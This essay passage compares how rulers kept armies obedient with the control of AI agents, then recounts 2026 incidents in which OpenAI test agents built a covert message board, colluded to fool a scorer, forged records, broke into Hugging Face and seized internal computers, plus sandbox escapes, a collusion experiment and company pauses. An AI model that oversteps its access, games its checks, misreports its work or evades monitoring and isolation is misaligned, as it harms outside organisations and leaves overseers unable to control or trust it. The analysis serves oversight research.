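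The Janissaries were the Ottoman sultans' infantry. At first, officials filled the corps by taking boys from Christian families, mainly in the Balkans, converting them to Islam and forbidding them to marry or trade. Over the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries these rules broke down. Janissaries married, enrolled their sons and ran shops in Istanbul, which gave them their own money and friends in the city. They killed Osman II in 1622 amid reports that he planned to replace them, and in 1807 they helped depose Selim III, who had created a modern army alongside theirs. Mahmud II prepared more carefully, spending years winning over the artillery, the religious scholars and some of the Janissaries' own officers. When the corps mutinied in 1826, his gunners shelled its barracks and his troops killed thousands of Janissaries. Both the revolts that new forces provoked and Mahmud's victory with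 the help of loyal troops fit De Bruin's findings about rival forces.

The Bengal Army, the largest of the British East India Company's three armies in India, shows how subordinates who are too much alike can rebel together. Many of its soldiers were high-caste Hindus from the same districts of northern India, and they shared complaints about pay, overseas service and the Company's seizure of the kingdom of Awadh. In 1857 a rumour spread that the cartridges for a new rifle, which soldiers had to bite open, were greased with cow fat, which would defile Hindus, and pig fat, which would defile Muslims. At Meerut, officers put 85 men in irons for refusing the cartridges. The next day their comrades freed them, killed a number of Europeans and set off for Delhi, where they proclaimed the Mughal emperor their leader. Regiments hundreds of miles away now had a shared grievance and a leader to rally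 to. Most of the army's 74 regular infantry regiments either mutinied or were disarmed by their officers before they could.

The Company's other two armies, which recruited elsewhere, stayed almost entirely loyal, and soldiers from Punjab and Nepal helped to retake Delhi. Afterwards the British kept nearly all the artillery in their own hands and recruited from groups they thought unlikely to combine. In the example of the ten regiments, they were trying to stop a colonel from inferring the other colonels' decisions from his own.

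### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he had conquered the Aztec empire, which had several million people. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo uses this conquest and two others to argue that an AI system could take over the world without starting out stronger than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, says he is not a historian.

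Cortés defeated the Aztecs with an army made up mostly of local allies. Tlaxcala, an independent state that had fought the Aztecs for decades, attacked him when he arrived, lost, and then became his ally. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses, and the Tlaxcalans took in the survivors. Kokotajlo writes that by the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so at most about one man in a hundred was Spanish.

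In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process. A conqueror persuades people to obey by becoming a better "Schelling point" than his rivals, meaning the choice people settle on because they expect others to. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so he never has to beat everyone at once. This is Singh's account of a coup on a larger scale. Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards also had better weapons and more experience with unfamiliar peoples, but that neither advantage was overwhelming.

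When readers objected that smallpox explained much of the conquerors' success, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. His third example supports him. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand soldiers, and plague played no part. But smallpox swept through Mexico before the final siege, and Peru was in the middle of both a plague and a civil war when Francisco Pizarro arrived, so neither case shows that a small force would have won without disease or civil war. Asked about failures, Kokotajlo said that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. The cases do support his claim, which is only that such conquests are occasionally possible.

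The Tlaxcalans could probably have destroyed Cortés in the summer of 1520, when most of his surviving men were wounded, but they chose to use him against an enemy they hated more. A reader of the talk points out that peoples in the region were already looking for allies against one another. The Tlaxcalans got what they wanted from the alliance, and Spain treated them better than their neighbours for a long time afterwards. But the alliance also had a commitment problem, because Spain broke the treaties by taking control of the whole region, and the Tlaxcalans became less able to stop it as Spanish reinforcements arrived.

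In Kokotajlo's version for AI, one group of people with AI advisers defeats another, while the advisers gradually become the real rulers. The advisers would not need to overpower anyone at the start, as long as a government feared its rival more than it feared them. This is more plausible than a war of robots against all of humanity. But Cortés's reinforcements came from beyond Tlaxcala's reach, whereas a government might own the computers its advisers ran on. It could then switch the advisers off until it decided that it could not win without them.

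### Famous failures and ordinary obedience

Writers remember these cases because a guard turned on its master or a tiny force won. A fair sample would include the far larger number of armies that obeyed. The Janissaries served for about two and a half centuries before they killed a sultan, although they had earlier rioted and taken sides in succession disputes. The Bengal Army fought for the Company for a hundred years before it mutinied.

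Counts of coups, which are a better guide than famous stories, show that most rulers kept their armies obedient most of the time. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) records 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. If there were about 140 countries on average in those 61 years, that is roughly one attempt per country every 19 years. Attempts clustered in particular countries, so many had none. McMahon and Slantchev cite another count, in which coups caused only about 9% of all changes of leader between 1919 and 2004.

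These figures may also make control look better than it was. A president who raises officers' pay whenever they complain, and never touches their businesses, may have very little control over the army but avoid a coup because it already gets what it wants. The figure of one attempt every 19 years also cannot serve as a forecast for AI, because it comes from human soldiers, who were about as clever as their rulers. The statistics and the cases are more useful for showing which methods worked and why.

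### Which means of control carry over to AI agents

To keep control of armies, allies and slave soldiers, rulers divided them, watched them, kept them dependent, and relied on belief and shared interests. People can copy, inspect, retrain and shut down AI agents in ways they can't with soldiers, which makes some of these methods more effective and others less.

Dividing a force works poorly when its members are copies of the same AI. A colonel tempted to revolt cannot tell what the other nine think, but copies tend to decide alike, like the robots in the square, so a tempted copy can guess that the rest are tempted too. In the example, its estimate of *p* could rise from 0.1 to nearly 1 without any messages between them. A developer can isolate agents more thoroughly than a sultan could isolate barracks, but isolation would not change that estimate. De Bruin's results suggest relying on a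 force that has its own reason to resist. For AI, that might mean monitors from a different developer with different training, much as Drexler proposes. British policy after 1857 followed similar reasoning, but the British then also had to manage soldiers who distrusted one another. A company with several kinds of AI would likewise have more systems to understand.

Developers' greatest advantage over past rulers is surveillance. Many British officers in 1857 insisted until the last moment that their own regiments were loyal, and they could only wait to find out. A developer can record everything an agent does and partly examine how it reaches its decisions. The developer can also give the same model a staged chance to revolt a thousand times, deleting its memory after each test. A ruler who repeatedly tested his officers this way would soon lose them. These tests work less well if the model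 can tell them from real opportunities, and people or trustworthy machines must read the results.

Dependence also applies to AI agents, because they need computers and electricity that people own. But it gives owners control only while the agents run on their machines, since a copy that got out could run on somebody else's. Owners also come to depend on their agents. The sultans kept the Janissaries for two centuries after they had become dangerous, largely because they had no other army ready. A company can go back to an older model in an afternoon if it has kept one working and can accept worse results. But a plan to replace subordinates gives them a reason to act first, as the Janissaries did when they overthrew Osman II. Salib and Goldstein's misaligned AI has the same reason when it expects retraining. Mahmud II kept his preparations to abolish the Janissaries secret, which would be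 difficult for a company whose agents read its email.

The threat of shutdown is a weaker means of control than the threat of execution, which frightened soldiers because they wanted to live. Shutdown deters an agent only if it would frustrate the agent's aims, and such an agent, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, would rather prevent it. An agent with no such aims will not fear shutdown, though it may not want power either.

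A soldier obeyed partly because he expected the others to obey, as in Hume's account of opinion, and a ruler could only try to influence what his men heard. Developers control much more of what an AI agent sees. If the agent has met many staged opportunities, or has read about them, it can never be sure that a new one is real. This lowers its estimate of *p* with little effort from developers. But an agent that has learned to doubt what its developers show it may also doubt their promises, and a bargain with AI would depend on those promises.

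In some regimes, shared interest did the most to keep soldiers loyal. Governments that come out of a rebellion tend to last a very long time. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine attribute this to leaders who share power with the commanders they fought beside. Years of fighting together make each side's promises believable. AI agents have no such history with their developers. An outside enemy, as in McMahon and Slantchev's model, may not unite them either, because a general usually falls with the government he serves, while an AI agent could go on running on the conqueror's computers.

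Developers can instead try to create the shared interest through training. The mamluks are the nearest historical precedent, since their owners took them as children and shaped what they cared about. The training worked well enough that as-Salih's mamluks kept fighting after he died. He presumably hoped they would also protect his son, but nobody could test that while he was alive.

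## Whether AI agents act on their own and join together

A colonel who is thinking of revolt needs to know what the other colonels will do. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to tell one another what they were doing, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Some people see the episode as a warning that AI systems can unite against their owners, and others as a badly run test of software whose job was to hack. What it shows depends on which of four things one is looking for:

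- An agent may act outside its instructions, for example by using a password that it found but had no permission to use.
- Agents may coordinate on a task that somebody assigned to them as a group, such as writing different parts of one program.
- Agents may collude, which means cooperating against the interests or instructions of the people they work for.
- Agents may form a lasting coalition, which holds together after the task ends and pursues aims that nobody gave it.

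Soldiers have done all four. Looters acted outside their orders, legions coordinated to build bridges, the mutineers of 47 BC colluded, and the mamluks formed a lasting coalition that ruled Egypt for more than 250 years.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cautions that words such as "planning" and "colluding" describe how agents behave and don't imply humanlike understanding or intent. The same applies to "wanted" and "believed", which investigators use to describe what agents write in their chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem.

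### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each received software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had broken in. The agents were told that no other method would count. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them at once, each in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), and some could work for days. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off safeguards that normally stop them from hacking.

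Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone. On 8 July, they report, an agent concluded it could not solve its task. It had noticed that other agents fetched software packages from the same internal store, so it left a message there asking for help.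 Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the flaws. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the program would also check how they had obtained them. So hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way to make their cheating look legitimate.

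One agent, which had an unusually large budget of computing time, sent the others hundreds of assignments. On 10 July another agent found login credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed on the public internet, and shared them. Early the next day it found a way to read private files on the company's servers. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work and joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. The agents ran commands on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

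The attack faded before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that had done most to coordinate the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Three days later it disclosed an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

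Meanwhile, other agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a cluster of research computers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to these agents. The next day, OpenAI linked them to the break-in, told Hugging Face and began to contain them. It later delayed training runs for its most advanced models.

OpenAI could have noticed much sooner. Agents had been leaving notes for one another in the same store since 12 May, and a team saw some of this later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, but the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again within about a day. Axios'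 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Unlike any sultan with his soldiers, OpenAI had written records of the agents' plans, but nobody understood them in time.

### What the agents wanted

Early reports, including Fortune (2026), said the agents were looking for the test's answers, and OpenAI's account also calls looking up solutions a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of the 100 agents they examined from those that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, and 89 gave solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or making the group stronger. An AI model sorted the reasons into overlapping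 categories, and no person checked the sorting in detail, so the difference between 97 and 89 means little. When the model picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions for about 30. On either account, the agents were trying to pass the test.

The agents often wrote that their actions were out of bounds. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. A third asked the board whether it might email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six considered telling a human, but none did. Some of those who considered it wrote that reporting was not their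 task, or that they had no user to tell.

The incident therefore counts as collusion as well as agents acting outside their instructions, because agents with separate tasks worked together to get round both the rules of the test and OpenAI's attempt to isolate them. Most of their deception was aimed at the scoring program. At least 96 transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, though those the investigators found were small and obvious trials. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. That makes the collusion less alarming than a plot against OpenAI would have been, but a company that relied on automatic audits would still not know what its agents had done if they forged records to fool those audits.

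Wijk and colleagues could read only a small part of the evidence themselves, so they delegated most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. These agents often managed other agents. They were coordinating on an assigned task, and they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis in six days, but their work was unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets.

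The same model had supplied roughly 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model had supplied the rest. In one case, a Sol agent described an attacker's behaviour without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to look again, suggested that the first had overstated the problem. Wijk and colleagues did not find that either agent had lied, but they could not rule out that the model had covered for the agents it was examining. OpenAI could also set the scope of their work and remove confidential details, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

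### Other companies' agents

Wijk and colleagues say that other companies' agents have improvised message boards, as OpenAI's did. They cite an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, about unsanctioned behaviour during its own cybersecurity tests. If different developers' models do this independently, it is less likely to be a quirk of one company's training.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The tests were misconfigured, and an agent told to attack a practice target may not realise that it has reached a real one. On these facts, the breaches are evidence that agents went beyond the limits of their tests, perhaps without knowing it, but not that they joined together.

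### An experiment on collusion

Accidents like the one at OpenAI are hard to interpret because nobody controlled the conditions. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, set up situations in which they could measure collusion. A group of agents shares a job, such as dividing up software repairs or arranging the transfer of hospital patients. The agents discuss it for several rounds, and then each chooses what to do. Every combination of choices has a score *F*, which the group is supposed to make as high as possible. Two or more agents count as colluding if their choices bring the score down by at least some threshold Δ:

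*F*(normal) − *F*(actual) ≥ Δ

Here *F*(normal) is the score when the group works as intended. Suppose a software team normally scores 100, but two of its agents arrange to take the easy repairs and the score falls to 88. If the threshold is 10, the loss of 12 exceeds it and the arrangement counts as collusion.

Agents may care about the group's job and still collude. Nakamura and colleagues describe an agent as if it were maximising (1 − λ)*F* + λ*C*, where *C* is the score for a private goal and λ is the weight it gives that goal, from 0 to 1. If taking the easy repairs is worth 60 to the pair's private goal and the normal plan is worth nothing to it, the pair prefers the easy repairs when

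88(1 − λ) + 60λ > 100(1 − λ)

which is true whenever λ is above one-sixth. The pair could therefore give the team's goal almost five times as much weight as its own and still collude. The models do not calculate λ. It is a way for researchers to describe how strongly a private goal seems to affect their behaviour.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and no private goal. Most of the nineteen models tested showed some tendency to collude, which the researchers call unprompted collusion. They also found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned in their messages to collude but often did not do so. A supervisor who read only the messages would therefore raise false alarms, and one who looked only at results would miss plots that had failed so far.

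"Collusion" may be too strong a word for some of the unprompted behaviour. In one example from Nakamura and colleagues, an agent uses the private channel to say which job it is taking and suggests that the two avoid doing the same thing. This sounds like good teamwork, though it could still harm the agents left out. Agents told to pursue a private goal were much more blatant, and one proposed nudging the others into the heavy work. A group can also score badly because its members plan badly, so the researchers compare it with normal runs.

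The private channel is artificial too, but the agents at OpenAI made one for themselves. *COLOSSEUM* is useful evidence that many models will make side arrangements when they can. We can learn little from it about lasting coalitions, because each game ends after the agents make one set of choices.

### A review of the wider evidence

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that might help an AI system escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself without help. For each study, three of the researchers separately judged whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result was likely to hold outside the experiment.

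The researchers judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but that evidence has serious flaws. The grade measures the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the outcome is. Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. Two studies of self-copying conflicted, so the researchers called that property "speculative". The evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, partly because a model may give the right answers from memory. No study scored highly on whether its result would hold in the real world.

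Three of the review's authors, including the lead author, work at the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group where Aguirre works, so a wish to play down the danger is unlikely to explain the review's cautious verdict. The authors also point out that they chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, and still found the evidence weak.

The review is less useful for judging whether agents join together. It covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it predates the models that broke into Hugging Face. None of its eight properties is cooperation between agents, so it could find nothing wrong with each agent individually and still fail to predict that they would rebel together. It also does not model how the properties might combine.

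By the review's standards, the Hugging Face incident avoids two weaknesses of the experiments. Nobody staged it to see whether agents would collude, and the company they attacked was real. It is good evidence that agents from one developer can collude on a large scale, but we can't estimate from one incident how often they would do so.

### Sceptical readings

The test may have encouraged the behaviour, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something. OpenAI also trains its models to work in groups on some tasks, and it thinks the unauthorised messages began when agents carried over habits from that training. Once an agent found the board, it may have taken other agents' requests as instructions. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it thought the next step was unauthorised, until another agent wrote "GO" and set a deadline of six minutes.

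But the instructions had ruled out other methods, and many agents wrote that they were breaking the rules. The behaviour also began in more ordinary tasks that were not about hacking. OpenAI's technical report traces it to a spreadsheet task in May that depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to break out through the package store and failed. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing protein database left the first note asking other agents for help.

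The conditions were also unusual in that many of the tasks had no known solution, though people in offices set impossible tasks too, usually by accident. Some agents had days to work on the tasks, and OpenAI had removed its usual safeguards. The company says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not test that claim, but they think one of those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The incident is therefore weak evidence about what the same models do in everyday products, but better evidence about what they may do when nothing stops them.

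Another possibility is that the agents were playing a part. Language models have learned from a great deal of fiction about machines that act as one, and these agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective". One told another to go ahead with a risky experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", a word from video games. The harm to Hugging Face was the same either way, but the explanation matters more for prediction, because agents that are playing a part may stop when their situation changes. *COLOSSEUM* found that agents often talk about colluding without doing it, so their language alone is poor evidence of collusion. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted on their talk for days and solved difficult technical problems along the way.

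A simpler explanation is that the agents were trying very hard to finish their work. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a reader replied that communication and concealment may just have been useful for completing the task. A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This explanation fits most of the evidence. It is not very reassuring, because trying to finish a task is also what leads Russell's coffee-fetching robot to resist being switched off. But it counts against the idea that the agents had a purpose of their own.

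### Signs of a lasting coalition

A lasting coalition would hold together from one task to the next, and the agents at OpenAI partly managed this. The agent that started the July message board passed its notes to another with the same task and more time left. A later group of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted some of the earlier group's methods. Agents had also rebuilt the board after OpenAI erased it, though they could have done so without remembering the old one. OpenAI had trained the research model while an earlier board was running, and people at the company told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up such boards since at least May. If copies of a model start cooperating whenever they find a way to communicate, erasing their messages will not stop them for long. Still, every agent on the board was there because OpenAI had given it a task, and it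 dropped out when its run ended.

Members of a coalition would also make sacrifices for one another. Some agents did this by running experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but might help the rest. One crashed permanently. Others volunteered under pressure from agents that were recruiting. But many of the volunteers had already seen the flag and thought the scorer would disqualify them for it anyway. One that agreed to end its run early wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." The agent that first proposed a way to send information about the scorer back to the board set up its own version, then removed it minutes before finishing because the risk to its score was too high. The evidence for a coalition would be stronger if agents had given up a good chance of success.

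The agents cooperated more readily than the anthropology suggests they would. Turkana raiders relied on the threat of a beating to keep men from shirking. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents doing only their own tasks and leaving the general work to others, and they describe no punishment for doing so. Trust was harder to establish. Although the agents were copies of the same model, they overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to wait and sometimes posted under the wrong name. After one such mix-up, at least 19 of them began signing messages with a code that others could check, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

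The hardest thing to show would be that the agents had an aim nobody had assigned. OpenAI says some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and information for the group. This is the closest evidence on record, but access was also useful for passing the test. One way to tell whether they had another aim would be to convince the agents that the scorer would accept their flags. Agents whose aim was the score would then submit the flags and stop, so any that kept gathering access would have developed a different aim. Evidence from the week after 13 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own network, might also help settle the question, but the independent investigation did not cover that week.

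A coalition would be even more convincing if it included models from several developers. Nearly all the agents on the board ran on one research model, and all belonged to one company, which could stop them once it understood what was happening. Reid and colleagues expect agents from different organisations to meet more and more often, some of them on the open internet, where no single owner could stop them all.

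## Whether people use the control they have when it is costly

OpenAI's staff had a chance to stop a misbehaving run of agents two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but didn't think it necessary. The ability to stop a system protects nobody if its owners won't use it, and the four views make different assumptions about whether they will. Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends on companies paying for limits and monitors, and stopping work when these fail. Aguirre expects competition to prevent this, so people could lose control as he predicts even if he is wrong that a superintelligence can't be controlled. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep delegating until stopping would do them too much harm. Salib and Goldstein rely less on stopping AI, but governments would have to be willing to enforce the duties they would attach to AI rights.

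A company can have sound business reasons not to pause. Suppose a two-week pause would cost it £500 million in delayed sales and cut the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points. The accident would cost the company £30 billion and everyone else £70 billion. The pause is then worth 0.02 × £30 billion = £600 million to the company, so it pauses. If a rival would also take £300 million of its business, the pause costs £800 million, and the company doesn't pause. If it had to pay for all £100 billion of the damage, the pause would be worth £2 billion to it, and it would pause despite the rival.

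### What the companies stopped in 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

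OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a total. One continuing cost is monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors.

The September pause was shorter but covered more. On 20 September a research model in training, which was supposed to work offline, got round OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause any activity behind a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert had top priority, staff took far longer than the policy allowed.

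OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. By then OpenAI had restricted the models' internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting training.

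During this pause, OpenAI also dropped its plan to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. It announced the decision on 28 September, saying that the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do and, in some tests, misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that safety always involves "a trade-off". The model was less "lazy" than its predecessor when a task became difficult, so OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

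OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months after shelving the earlier model, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). InfoCity's Russian-language article *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was OpenAI's first public system with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up the development of AI. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. So the September decision delayed a more capable model by some weeks but did not lead OpenAI to settle for a less capable one.

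Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused training in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links the pause to agents that had taken unauthorised action on the internet during tests. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails. The pause was to last weeks, so training in those environments has probably resumed, but it is less clear whether the external evaluations have.

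Anthropic paused for longer in the autumn. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, should have begun in November but would now start in January at the earliest, and later if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company had also suspended public releases of new frontier models, the most advanced kind. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that it had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems.

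Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, it warned investors in a filing that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused pretraining for more than a month to protect the new model from theft. This may be the same delay.

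These cases count against the claim that competition always keeps companies from stopping, because two close rivals each stopped valuable work while the other was still selling. They are weaker evidence about what companies would do if they had more to lose. OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI decided when they ended. The companies stopped training, tests and internal use, and shelved a model that no customer yet had. A hospital that ran its records on an AI agent would find stopping much harder. The faults of GPT-6.1 Astra would also have annoyed paying customers, so shelving it doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a model its customers liked if only outsiders bore the risk.

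### Promises to stop

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. If two companies followed this rule and were level with each other, neither would have to pause.

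Anthropic's later pauses show that a company may still stop after dropping a promise to do so. But a promise also lets other companies plan. OpenAI's executives would find it easier to hold back a model if they knew in advance that Anthropic would do the same, and Anthropic cannot give them that assurance if it decides case by case.

President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but none of these obliges a company to stop anything. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*. An agreement without legal force can still work while each signatory expects the others to keep it, much as Hume thought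 governments rest on opinion. It is least likely to hold when a company thinks it could gain a lot by breaking it.

### How much of the companies' own work AI does

AI companies now use AI agents heavily themselves. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised that work. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help, according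 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

These figures measure different things, so they can't be added together or used to rank the companies. Anthropic's 80% is a share of code, while its 26% comes from ratings of who leads a piece of work. OpenAI's milestone is a threshold it defined itself. An engineer could make every decision about a program and still have Claude write nearly all of it, and an agent could choose which experiments to run without writing any code. Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share of the research. They also sell these systems, so they benefit from impressive figures, though such figures also invite regulation.

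UNN reports that a November study by METR, an outside group, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If so, a company that stopped using AI in its research would need about a year to make the progress that a rival still using it would make in six months.

### People who defer to a chatbot

Someone who uses a chatbot at home can stop far more easily than an AI company can, because they only have to close the window. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that people were letting it take over their judgement. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, and Raymond Douglas, another of the researchers, also worked on the theory of gradual disempowerment.

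They count people as disempowered in a given situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A conversation seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

- Reality distortion potential is high when, for example, Claude confirms a user's belief in a government plot against him.
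- Value judgement distortion potential is high when a user relies on Claude to say what is right and wrong.
- Action distortion potential is high when a user leaves many personal decisions to Claude, such as what to write to a partner.

One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger version graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The stronger version's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, and it still allows many disagreements about whether a case is moderate or severe.

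Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The other two kinds each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

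The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user acted on a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, a user acted against their own values. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

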